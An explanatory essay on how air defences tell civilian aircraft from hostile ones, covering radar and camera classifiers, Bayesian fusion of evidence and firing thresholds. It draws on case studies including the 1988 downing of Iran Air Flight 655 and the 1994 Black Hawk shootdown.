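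A radar classifier is most likely to misidentify rare civilian aircraft, such as survey planes, firefighting aircraft, one-off conversions and old airliners that only a few cargo companies still fly. Test sets are unlikely to include many of these, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong with little effect on its average accuracy. A few civilians also own retired military jets. Even a classifier that recognised one correctly would report a military type, although the aircraft is now civilian.

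### From a type to a decision

Correctly identifying an aircraft's type does not establish who owns it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly the Su-27. *Who Goes There* reports that the American armed services agreed no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy.

Outsiders can't easily check how well military systems recognise aircraft. The OTA expected armed forces to keep secret which features their software relies on, because an enemy who knew the features could hide or alter them. It also thought they could not share the software with every ally. Secret systems may be much better than the published ones, since their owners have more recordings of real aircraft, but they may also have weaknesses that nobody outside has been able to find. A government that wants to let such software fire without a person's approval would need to test it on airliners, rare civilian types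 and military aircraft together, and count separately how many civilian aircraft it labelled as military.

An autonomous weapon can safely use a radar match only as a reason not to fire. If the echo fits a civilian type, the weapon should not fire on its own, even though the aircraft might be a military tanker or patrol aircraft built on the same airframe. A match with a military type is evidence that the aircraft is military, but not that it is hostile. If the echo fits no type in the library, the track should remain unknown, even if the nearest type scores highly.

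## Cameras and infrared: telling an airliner, a light aircraft and a drone apart

A high-resolution radar measures an aircraft mostly along one line. A camera records its outline, including the positions of the wings, tail and engines, and at short range it also shows paint and markings, which radar cannot. Photographs are also easier for people to check. Most people could tell from a sharp photograph that an A320 is an airliner, but few could recognise one from a radar range profile.

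A single picture doesn't show how far away an aircraft is. A light aircraft with a 12-metre wingspan at 8 km looks the same size as a drone with a 3-metre wingspan at 2 km, because both span 1.5 milliradians. The system has to get the distance from a radar or a laser. It also needs help finding the aircraft, because a camera that shows fine detail has a narrow view. If each pixel covers 20 microradians, which is 2 cm at 1 km, a sensor 640 pixels wide covers a strip of sky only 256 metres across at 20 km.

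### Light, heat and clear air

An ordinary camera can detect an aircraft only if it looks lighter or darker than the sky behind it. At night, the camera may record only the aircraft's lights. A thermal camera works in the dark because it detects infrared radiation from warm objects. Engines and exhausts are the warmest parts, but a jet flying towards the camera hides much of its exhaust. Air friction and compression also warm the aircraft's skin, by about 28°C at 250 metres per second but by little more than 1°C at 55 metres per second. A slow aircraft with a small piston engine is therefore harder to pick out.

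Haze removes contrast with distance. If *V* is the visibility in a weather report, the share of an object's contrast that survives over a distance *R* is roughly

*e*^(−3.9*R*/*V*).

At 20 km, that leaves 14 per cent when the visibility is 40 km, 2 per cent when it is 20 km, and 0.04 per cent when it is 10 km. Infrared often gets through dry haze better than visible light because the haze particles are smaller than the infrared wavelength. Cloud droplets are large enough to block both.

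Cloud and poor visibility stopped an engagement over Poland on 20 November 2026. During a Russian attack on Ukraine, a Swedish Gripen fighter under NATO command chased an object that had crossed the border. The pilot had a "condition based order", which let him decide to fire if the target met certain conditions. Rzeczpospolita's *Szwedzki Gripen ścigał rosyjski pocisk nad Polską. Generał ujawnia, dlaczego nie strzelił* (2026) reports that he thought it was probably a Kh-101 cruise missile but held fire because he could not identify it by eye or with the fighter's electro-optical sensors. General Ireneusz Nowak, Poland's operational commander, blamed exceptionally difficult weather.

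The pilot may well have been right about the missile. Meier (2026) reports in *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland* that three objects fell in south-eastern Poland and that the defence minister identified one as a Kh-101 cruise missile. Nobody was hurt, but such a missile can carry a large warhead, and the next one could hit a town. Earlier in the year, Poland had changed its procedures to allow some engagements without visual identification if other evidence identifies the threat.

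On 30 July, a Russian Kh-101 missile hit a field in eastern Poland. Six minutes earlier, at 3:40 a.m., a Polish F-16 near the border and some of Poland's ground-based air defences were also tracking a second object, which neither the F-16's pilot nor his commanders could identify. It was a Ukrainian MiG-29. Gen. Ireneusz Nowak told Rzeczpospolita (*Gen. Ireneusz Nowak nie wyklucza*, 2026) that if the Ukrainian pilot had lost concentration for 30 seconds, he would have entered Polish airspace, and Poland might have had to decide whether to fire. Ukraine had been sending Poland the tracks of Russian missiles and drones but not of its own aircraft, whose movements it guards closely. After the incident, it began reporting its aircraft near the border.

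The new Polish rule is still defensible for a missile that allied sensors have followed since launch. In the longer interview, Rzeczpospolita's *Gen. Nowak* (2026), the general said the July missile flew just above the treetops and had a very weak radar echo, so a pilot who waited for a clear view might never get one. But the "other evidence" has to include reliable information about where friendly aircraft are, which Poland did not have on 30 July.

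### How many pixels it takes

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, published a rule for how much detail an observer needs. He had people look at scale models of military targets through image intensifiers, then found the finest pattern of dark and light stripes they could make out under the same conditions. He counted how many cycles, each made of one dark stripe and one light stripe, would fit across the target's smallest dimension when observers succeeded half the time. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per cycle.

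The table applies his figures to a camera with 20 microradians per pixel, viewing three aircraft nose-on. The fuselage widths are 4 metres for an airliner, 1.2 metres for a light aircraft and 0.5 metres for an attack drone.

| Task | Cycles | Pixels | Airliner | Light aircraft | Attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 1 | 2 | 100 km | 30 km | 12.5 km |
| Recognise what kind of aircraft it is | 4 | 8 | 25 km | 7.5 km | 3.1 km |
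| Identify the exact type | 6.4 | 13 | 16 km | 4.7 km | 2 km |

At 20 km, each pixel covers 0.4 metres. The airliner's fuselage spans 10 pixels, or 5 cycles, which is enough to recognise it. The light aircraft's fuselage spans 3 pixels, which is only enough to detect it. Its wings span more than 25 pixels, but from the front they are about 20 cm thick, or half a pixel, and may be hard to see against the sky.

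Because Johnson's figures mark a 50 per cent chance of success, later Army models added a curve for the cases in between. If *N* is the number of cycles available and *N*₅₀ the number in the table, the chance of success is

*P* = *r*^*E* / (1 + *r*^*E*), where *r* = *N*/*N*₅₀ and *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*r*.

This gives a 69 per cent chance of recognising the airliner at 20 km and a 31 per cent chance of identifying its type. An observer would detect the light aircraft 82 per cent of the time but recognise it only 5 per cent of the time, so a system required to classify it at that distance would be guessing.

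These distances assume clear air and perfect optics. A lens blurs fine detail by an amount that depends on the wavelength. A lens would have to be about 60 cm wide to resolve 20 microradians at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, which many thermal cameras use, but only 24 cm wide at 4 micrometres, which more expensive cooled cameras use.

Johnson's rule also ignores how clearly the coarser features stand out. Two cameras can lose the finest stripes at the same point even though one shows everything larger with much stronger contrast. In the 2000s the Army's modellers replaced his count with the Targeting Task Performance metric. For every stripe width, it compares the target's contrast *C* with the lowest contrast *C*min that an observer could see through that camera, and adds up the results:

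∫ √(*C* / *C*min(*f*)) d*f*,

where *f* is the number of cycles per milliradian and the sum covers only the stripes that are visible. Haze lowers *C*, so the metric falls on a murky day although the pixel count is unchanged. Both methods describe human observers, so a buyer can use them to choose a camera but has to test a classifier separately.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program with millions of numbers called weights. During training, software compares the network's output with the correct label for each picture and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Many networks begin by sliding small filters over the picture. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 multiplies three neighbouring pixels by those numbers and adds the results. On pixels with brightness 10, 10 and 50 it gives 40, which marks an edge, and on a plain patch of sky it gives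 0. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns, such as a wing joining a fuselage. An aircraft three pixels wide contains very little detail for the filters to detect.

The last layer produces one score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a network gives a picture these scores:

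| | Light aircraft | Drone | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Softmax result | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% |

If the scores were −6, −3 and −7 instead, the percentages would be the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The network can therefore report a drone with 94 per cent confidence even if it detected almost nothing in the picture that resembles one. The figure means only that the object looks more like a drone than like the other two, which does not help if it is something else, such as a powered paraglider. Open-set methods, which allow the answer "none of these", partly solve this problem.

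Even with the right classes, the reliability of a network's confidence figure depends on its training images. Engineers can adjust a network so that, on images like those it was trained on, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. That adjustment may no longer hold if the network was trained mostly on low-wing aircraft seen from the side and is then shown a high-wing one from below, or if it was trained only on summer recordings and is then used in snow.

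In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested image-recognition networks on general photographs to which they had added noise, blur, fog, snow and other damage. A standard network correctly identified 76 per cent of the clean pictures and about 39 per cent of the damaged ones. Newer networks hold up better, but a defender would still need to test them in local weather.

Published tests on flying objects tend to use short distances. In 2020 Svanström, Englund and Alonso-Fernandez, at Halmstad University in Sweden, filmed aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and birds, and trained networks to find and label them. The networks scored 0.76 on the thermal video and 0.78 on the ordinary video, where 1 would mean finding every object with no false alarms. The drones were never more than 200 metres away. A current network would probably score higher on the same clips, but that score would not show how well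 it would perform on a three-pixel aircraft at 20 km.

Video, unlike a still picture, can show a bird's wingbeat. A bird beating its wings five times a second completes a beat every six frames at 30 frames a second, and neither a drone nor an aeroplane moves like that. Gliding birds don't either, so this cue works only some of the time. Separating drones from birds has also attracted more attention than separating drones from light aircraft. In the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge, a research competition that began in 2017, the organisers label only the drones, so a network loses no more marks for mistaking a light aircraft for a drone than for mistaking a bird for one.

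### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Good resolution did not stop F-15s from shooting down two US Army Black Hawks in clear weather over northern Iraq in 1994. The lead pilot reported two "Hinds", NATO's name for the Mi-24 gunship, then flew past the helicopters about 300 metres to one side and 150 metres above them.

At that distance, about 335 metres in a straight line, a person with normal sight can separate details roughly 10 cm apart. A Black Hawk's cabin is about 2.4 metres wide, so the pilot had around 12 cycles across it, nearly twice what Johnson's rule requires for identification. But the F-15 was flying some 165 metres per second faster than the helicopters and was within 500 metres of them for only about four and a half seconds, while its pilot also had to avoid the sides of a valley. He had already named the helicopters' type before he got his closest view, which did not change his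 mind.

The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, much as a Mi-24 carries its weapons. "The Black Hawk did not even cross my mind," the pilot said later. Nobody had told the pilots that American helicopters in the area often flew with these tanks, or taught them that Iraqi Mi-24s were light brown and tan while the Black Hawks were dark green. The Black Hawks carried large American flags on their doors, noses, bellies and tanks.

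An image classifier can fail for the same reason. If its training pictures show Mi-24s only with stub wings and Black Hawks only without external fuel tanks, it will learn to tell them apart mainly by the wings, and it will label a Black Hawk carrying tanks on similar wings as a Mi-24. Engineers who know about the tanks can correct this by adding pictures of Black Hawks with them. A higher-resolution camera would not help, because it would only show the wings more clearly.

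The safeguards around the pilot also failed. His wingman flew past and radioed "Tally 2", which sounded like confirmation, though he later said he meant only that he had seen two helicopters. The F-15s' equipment had received a correct encrypted reply, but only briefly. Controllers on a radar plane had symbols for friendly helicopters in the same place on their screens, but none of them intervened. The lead pilot fired about two minutes after his report.

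### Drones that fly like light aircraft

A small propeller aircraft flying low at 50 metres per second could now be a long-range attack drone, though for most of the jet age it was unlikely to be a bomber. The Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, has a piston engine and cruises at about that speed, and several Ukrainian drones are similar. A two-seat sports aircraft can match these drones in speed, height and engine type. It differs mainly in size and shape, which a camera shows only at close range.

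On 20 March 2026 an Alto NG, a Czech-built two-seater, crashed near Kolomna, south-east of Moscow, killing the aviation blogger Pavel Koshkin and his passenger. The crash happened at about 3:30 pm, according to a statement from Russia's air transport agency in Russian Aviation's *Private plane crashes in Moscow Region killing two people* (2026). Within hours, claims appeared that air defences had mistaken the aircraft for a Ukrainian drone. Ukrinform's *Light aircraft crashes near Moscow* traces the first claim through one Telegram channel to another, which cited unnamed sources.

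The wreckage provided better evidence. Kyiv Post's *Russian Influencer Killed After Air Defenses Mistook his Plane for Ukrainian Drone*, drawing on the independent Russian outlet Mediazona, reports that analysts who examined the wreckage thought a missile from a Tor, a short-range air-defence system, had probably hit the aircraft. It crashed near an Iskander missile factory, an obvious target for Ukrainian drones.

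Officials have confirmed the crash but not the cause. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia, listed two dead and an open investigation, and no findings were public by late May. A shootdown is the most likely explanation on this evidence, but it remains unproven. It is also uncertain what the aircraft was transmitting. A fellow blogger in France said that Koshkin always flew with his transponder on and a flight plan filed, but the blogger was describing his habits and may not have known about that particular flight.

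Danish soldiers may have made a similar mistake with a much larger aircraft. On the evening of 28 September 2025, after a series of unexplained drone sightings in Denmark and Norway, soldiers at the Borris firing range fired 43 shots at what they thought was a drone. But the Danish Defence Command said the shooting happened at 8:20 p.m., about ten minutes after an airliner had passed over, and the chief of defence said that nobody had fired at a manned aircraft.

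The broadcaster TV2 found evidence of earlier gunfire, summarised in sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). A Widerøe Dash 8 with flashing lights flew directly over the range at 2,800 metres between 8:06 and 8:07. At 8:09 a resident texted that someone had just shot at a plane over the camp. Another witness said he rang the police at 8:15 to report gunfire and a suspected drone. If the police log confirms that call, the soldiers either fired before 8:20 or fired twice. This undermines the official account but does not show what they were aiming at. In July 2026 the police were still investigating, and the defence minister had asked for a review.

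An airliner is easy to mistake for a drone at night. Suppose the airliner was flying at 130 metres per second at a height of 2,800 metres. To an observer directly below, its lights would cross the sky at about 2.7 degrees per second. A drone 200 metres up would cross at about the same rate if it flew at only 9 metres per second. An observer who expects a drone and has no measured distance can easily take the airliner for one. In this case, a live feed of civilian air traffic on a phone would have shown an airliner overhead.

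### Protecting slow, low aircraft

Light aircraft lack much of what helps protect an airliner from being misidentified. They often fly without a flight plan, outside the airways, and take off from grass strips that have no controller. Some have no transponder. Hills hide light aircraft from radar until they are close. This was harmless while defenders had little reason to fear slow aircraft.

The word "drone" also makes people quicker to fire. A crew that believes nobody is on board loses the strongest reason to hesitate, and during a raid nearly every slow track may be a drone. If there are 27 drones and one sports aircraft, a crew that shoots at everything will be right 96 per cent of the time, and that record will encourage it to continue.

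Russia's response has been to restrict civilian flights. *Russia plans broad aviation restrictions as Ukrainian drones keep disrupting airspace* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that a Russian pilots' association said in May 2026 the authorities would ban most non-scheduled civilian flights below 5,100 metres over a large part of European Russia. The head of one flying club linked the plan to the danger of air defences hitting civilian aircraft by mistake. Such a ban reduces the number of aircraft at risk, but it also makes air-defence crews more certain that any remaining aircraft is hostile, which puts a pilot who gets lost at greater risk.

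A slow target at least leaves time to look. With the camera described earlier, a light aircraft becomes recognisable at about 7.5 km. At 55 metres per second, it then takes 100 seconds to come within 2 km, so in clear weather a battery can usually wait for a usable picture. An autonomous weapon should be required to wait, and the track should stay classified as unknown until the picture is good enough. Cloud or darkness should not shorten the wait. This requirement is a disadvantage in a mass attack, because if ten objects arrive together, a battery with one camera has only ten seconds for each.

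Even a clear picture may not be enough to tell a light aircraft from a drone, because Ukraine has turned some light aircraft into drones. In April 2024 it struck Yelabuga, more than 1,000 km inside Russia, with what appeared from video to be an Aeroprakt A-22, a two-seater popular with amateur pilots, packed with explosives. A camera would correctly identify such an aircraft as an A-22, but that would not show whether anyone was in it. A human head is about 15 cm wide, and the same camera would get 8 pixels across it only when the aircraft was within about 940 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the camera at 55 metres per second would cover that distance in 17 seconds.

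## Combining the evidence, and the case of Iran Air Flight 655

Every way of identifying an aircraft can fail, so an air-defence system combines whatever evidence it has about a track into one identity. It matches each report to a track, gives the report a weight, updates the identity and compares the result with the certainty its commanders require before firing. If it matches a report to the wrong track, the later steps use accurate evidence about one aircraft to identify another.

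### Matching reports to tracks

When a transponder reply arrives, the software predicts where each nearby track should be at that instant, measures the distance from the reply to each prediction, and divides it by the expected error. If the radar track is uncertain by 300 metres and the reply by 200, the combined error is √(300² + 200²), or about 360 metres. A reply 600 metres from track A and 1,500 metres from track B is then 1.7 times the expected error from A and 4.2 times from B. If the limit, which engineers call a gate, is 3 times the expected error, the software attaches the reply to A and rules out B.

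When aircraft fly close together, both can fall inside the gate, and assigning each reply to the nearest track can produce errors. Suppose one reply lies 1 unit from track A and 1.5 from track B, and a second lies 1.2 units from A and 6 from B. A program that handles them in that order assigns the first reply to A, then can't assign the second because it is too far from B. If the program considers both replies together, it assigns the first to B and the second to A, which is the only arrangement that accounts for both. When two arrangements fit about equally well, the software should leave the replies unassigned until the aircraft separate.

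### Weighing each report

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. The odds that an aircraft is hostile after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely that evidence is from a hostile aircraft than from a civilian one. With *H* for hostile, *C* for civilian and *E* for the evidence:

*P*(*H*|*E*) / *P*(*C*|*E*) = [*P*(*H*) / *P*(*C*)] × [*P*(*E*|*H*) / *P*(*E*|*C*)].

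*P*(*H*|*E*) is the probability of *H* given *E*. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, even seemingly alarming evidence leaves the probability of *H* unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, an air-defence battery detects 970 airliners and 30 attackers. Two per cent of the airliners give no readable reply, and no attacker replies. A radar recogniser then classifies the silent tracks. It correctly identifies 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the silent airliners as attackers.

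| Tracks | Airliners | Attackers | Chance that one of these tracks is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| Silent | 19.4 | 30 | 61% |
| Silent and flagged | 0.97 | 28.5 | 97% |

The starting odds that an aircraft is an attacker are 30 to 970. Silence is 50 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner (100 per cent against 2), and a flag is 19 times as likely (95 against 5). Multiplying the starting odds by 50 and then by 19 gives about 29 to 1, or a probability of 97 per cent. Even so, if the battery saw this traffic every week, it would classify about one airliner a week as an attacker.

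The probability that a track is hostile also depends on how many of the aircraft are attackers. With 3 attackers and 997 airliners, a track with the same silence and the same flag is only 74 per cent likely to be hostile.

NATO's standard STANAG 4162 describes an "identification data combining process", which engineers have presented at open conferences as a Bayesian method. Each source's report becomes a set of likelihoods, which the software combines with starting probabilities. A separate step then turns the result into a label such as friend or hostile. The numbers that armed forces load into the software are secret, so outsiders who know the method still cannot check its results.

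Many forces have relied instead on fixed lists of rules. A list might class a track as hostile if it comes from enemy territory, gives no friendly reply and flies above a set speed. A crew can memorize the list, and an investigator can check afterwards whether they followed it. But each rule is either met or not, so an aircraft just over the speed threshold counts the same as one at twice that speed. The result is also the same however many airliners are in the area.

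### When two checks fail together

The 97 per cent figure holds only if the recogniser works as well on silent airliners as on the rest, and it may not. Heavy rain or jamming can spoil both the transponder reply and the radar echo, and a damaged aircraft may have a dead transponder and an unusual shape. If the recogniser flags 30 per cent of silent airliners instead of 5, it flags 5.8 airliners along with the 28.5 attackers. A flagged track is then 83 per cent likely to be hostile, but software that treats the transponder and radar evidence as independent will still display 97 per cent.

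*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* uses a simpler example, in which two checks each wrongly mark 10 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile. If the errors are independent and a shooter fires only when both checks indicate a hostile aircraft, 1 per cent of friendly aircraft would be fired on. The paper notes in a footnote that the checks may not be independent, since battle damage could change an aircraft's signature and disable its transponder. If the same aircraft fail both checks, the error rate stays at 10 per cent.

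Even a 1 per cent error rate can be too high. The rate is a share of all friendly aircraft, not of the aircraft fired at, so with 1,000 friendly and 10 enemy aircraft in the air, ten friendly aircraft would be shot at. In exercises in the early 1990s, a few per cent of the targets identified as hostile were actually friendly. According to the study, this might be tolerable in a struggle for survival against the Warsaw Pact, but in a smaller war with mostly friendly aircraft in the sky, such errors could bring down as many friendly aircraft as the enemy did.

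People's reports can depend on each other too. If one operator identifies an aircraft as a fighter and three colleagues repeat the claim, the commander has no more evidence than the first report provided.

### How sure is sure enough?

The cost of each kind of mistake determines how certain a defender should be before firing. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *K* the cost of destroying a civilian aircraft, and *L* the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing has the lower expected cost only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which is the same as

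*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

| Cost of destroying an airliner, compared with missing an attacker | Certainty needed | Silent (61%) | Silent and flagged, shared causes (83%) | Silent and flagged, independent (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| 10 times as high | 91% | Hold | Hold | Fire |
| 50 times as high | 98% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

In the middle row, a wrong assumption about independence is enough to turn "hold" into "fire".

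*K* and *L* are hard to quantify, but one crude method is to count deaths. The attack on the USS Stark killed 37 people and the loss of Flight 655 killed 290, which would put the threshold at 290/327, or 89 per cent. If the ship's other defences would stop half of all attackers, *L* halves and the threshold rises to 94 per cent. No such calculation makes an attack lawful, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target applies whatever the values of *K* and *L*.

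The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. While the aircraft is far away, waiting adds little risk, and the aircraft may answer the radio or change course. Waiting becomes riskier as the aircraft approaches, but having less time to decide doesn't make the aircraft more likely to be hostile.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and American warships were escorting tankers there. On 3 July the cruiser USS Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, was firing at Iranian gunboats after one reportedly shot at its helicopter. The crew had reason to fear an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend.

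Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had testimony and the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which recorded each track second by second. Times here are in Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind Iran, and miles are nautical miles (1.85 km).

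At 6:47 Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Its transponder was sending the civilian code 6760. The cruiser's radar detected the plane 47 miles away, and the computer numbered the track 4474. American ships in the area had a standing order to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an operator gave the track that label. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it.

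At 6:48 the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the cruiser, reported the same aircraft over a data link as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly matched both tracks to one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474. Nothing alerted the operators to the change, according to Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992).

The Vincennes sent its first radio warning at 6:49. A minute later the identification supervisor read 1100 on his display, a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. At about the same time the forward gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

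At 6:51 Rogers's air-warfare officer told the task force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live radar data to check the report against. Around then an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

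The aircraft was 20 miles from the ship at 6:52, and Rogers held fire because his crew had detected no fighter radar. During the next minute he heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. At 6:54:05 he turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later. At 6:54:43 the first hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet, and everyone on board died. The airliner had still been climbing, inside its assigned airway, when it was hit.

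### The military code, the timetable and the warnings

The airliner never sent code 1100, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to answer in that military mode. The investigators traced the error to the gate, the small area from which the supervisor's display picked up replies. He had to position the gate by hand, and it did not follow its target. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then did not move the gate for almost 90 seconds. In that time the aircraft flew roughly 12 km towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

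A signal from the ground would not normally travel so far, but layers of air over the sea were bending radio waves along the surface that day. This explanation fits the code's brief appearance, but it is likely rather than proven because nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code. The Aegis computer, which interrogated aircraft automatically and filed the replies by track, recorded only 6760.

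The timetable should have helped the crew identify the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes their failure to find it there partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the late departure. But the time difference makes the failure harder to understand. The timetable gave the departure as 9:50 in Iranian time, and the ship's clocks, which ran half an hour behind Iran's, showed 9:47 when the aircraft took off. A sailor who forgot to convert would have found an almost perfect match, while one who converted correctly would have seen a flight running 27 minutes late, which is common for an airline.

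The unanswered warnings were even weaker evidence. By Cox's count, the ship sent seven on the military distress frequency, three on the international one and none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers were using. The investigation's summary gives five on the military frequency and four on the international one. The task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". If neither kind of aircraft answers, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't help tell them apart.

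The pilot could have listened to the international frequency, as requested in a notice to airmen. But he was busy with take-off and with two sets of controllers, and the investigators thought he probably wasn't listening. Even if he was, he might not have known that the calls were for him. The Vincennes's warnings described an aircraft by its course, speed and position, but never gave its transponder code. According to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one warning could not have been mistaken for a call to another aircraft. That warning, which included the code, came from the Sides about 40 seconds before the launch.

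### A climb reported as a descent

The tapes and the testimony disagree most about height.

| Time | Recorded on the tapes | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | F-14 at 9,000 feet |
| 6:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Descending, according to two operators |
| 6:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, according to an air controller |
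| 6:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet; about 445 knots and descending |

The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the captain's team. He repeated them whenever the circuit was free and was yelling by the end. The correct height was on his console and on that of the air-warfare officer, who passed the reports on to Rogers without checking the display. The large screens Rogers was using could not show height.

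Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit what they already believe. The investigators also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator or the listeners confused distance with height. In the last minute the distance fell from 16 miles to 10 while the height rose from about 11,000 feet to nearly 13,000. Such a mistake is easy to imagine, because "fifteen, fourteen, twelve" called aloud could have meant either miles or thousands of feet.

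Some of the memories may be of events after the launch. The air-control supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at 6 miles, and the tapes show the wreckage falling through that altitude about 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Rogers later gave a different explanation, which Dotterway describes using interviews with him. After the Vincennes dropped the number 4474, another ship gave it to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the number, got the A-6's data and reported a fast, descending aircraft. Cox presents this version as fact, but the investigation concluded that no tracks had been mixed up on the data link.

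The tapes partly support Rogers. HMS Manchester, a British destroyer, reported a friendly strike aircraft as track 4474 at 6:51. At 6:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The aircraft was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, close to the speed several of the crew remembered. The tapes don't show what the operator said, and the investigation's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal circuit the crew used for these reports.

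Dotterway compared the recorded and remembered figures statistically and concluded that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. Her method can show that the memories fit a second aircraft, but memories collected after a disaster are weak data. The U.S. Naval Institute account objects that Rogers had announced he would fire before track 4474 reappeared. That is a good reason to doubt that the A-6 prompted his first intention to fire, but he then held fire at 20 miles, so a false report after that could still have affected his final decision. The mix-up probably happened at one console, but it doesn't explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent until the missiles were launched.

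### What the captain of the Sides concluded

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, was watching the same track. In the U.S. Naval Institute account, he recalls that the aircraft was climbing, slow and sending no radar signals, and that no Iranian F-14 had ever attacked a ship. He judged that it was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

Carlson accepted the label "F-14" from the Vincennes and decided only that this F-14 was harmless, not that it was an airliner, as Cox writes. Two of his operators had read a transponder code in the 6700s and recognised a "haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of their ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the Vincennes had fired its missiles.

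When Carlson heard that the Vincennes intended to fire, he was astonished, but he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information and said nothing on the radio. He later accepted some responsibility for his silence. As a result, Rogers never received the second, largely independent judgement that the Sides could have provided.

The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was crossing in front of the Sides, not flying towards it, and Carlson wasn't in a gun battle. Carlson has also publicly criticised Rogers since. But in July 1988, before that dispute began, the investigation recorded much the same reasons for Carlson's judgement.

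### Did the errors decide the outcome?

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the F-14 label probably did not change the outcome. In his endorsement of the investigation, he argued that without it the track would have remained an assumed hostile and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield and was closing on the ship without answering, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

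Most of that evidence barely separates an attacker from an airliner:

| Evidence | How the crew took it | What an airliner on this route would do |
|---|---|---|
| It flew towards the ship | A possible attack | The same, because the ship was a mile from the airway's centre line |
| It was 3 to 4 miles off the centre line | Unlike earlier airliners | Quite possibly the same, in an airway 20 miles wide |
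| The ship detected no radar signals from it | An F-14 with its radar off | Much the same, since its weather radar was hard to detect from the ship |
| It came from Bandar Abbas | A military airfield | The same, as ten civilian flights were due to leave that day |

However, the aircraft flew on after the Sides aimed its missile-guidance radar at it, which suggested that it was an airliner. Carlson said Iranian military aircraft normally went home when that happened.

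The crew's experience also gave them a poor sense of how likely an unknown aircraft was to be military. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet the region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Sailors who encountered aircraft mostly through these challenges would come to expect a military one. The gun battle did make a real attack more likely, because Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during fighting in April.

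That left the military code and the descent as the strongest evidence of an attack, and both were false. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's team found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe's argument therefore seems too generous. It is more persuasive about the standing order, which classed an aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy until someone proved otherwise.

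Many people in the control room remembered hearing the F-14 report, and several believed it came from the ship's intelligence team, which denied making it. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. Rogers told investigators that the aircraft was reportedly descending, speeding up and moving into an attack position. He counted these as separate signs, though he heard them largely from the same few people.

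The U.S. Naval Institute account criticises the investigation for dwelling on the shortage of time without examining what caused it. Rogers had spent half an hour chasing gunboats at high speed and was inside Iranian waters when he fired on them. A slower approach might have given him more time to sort out the air picture.

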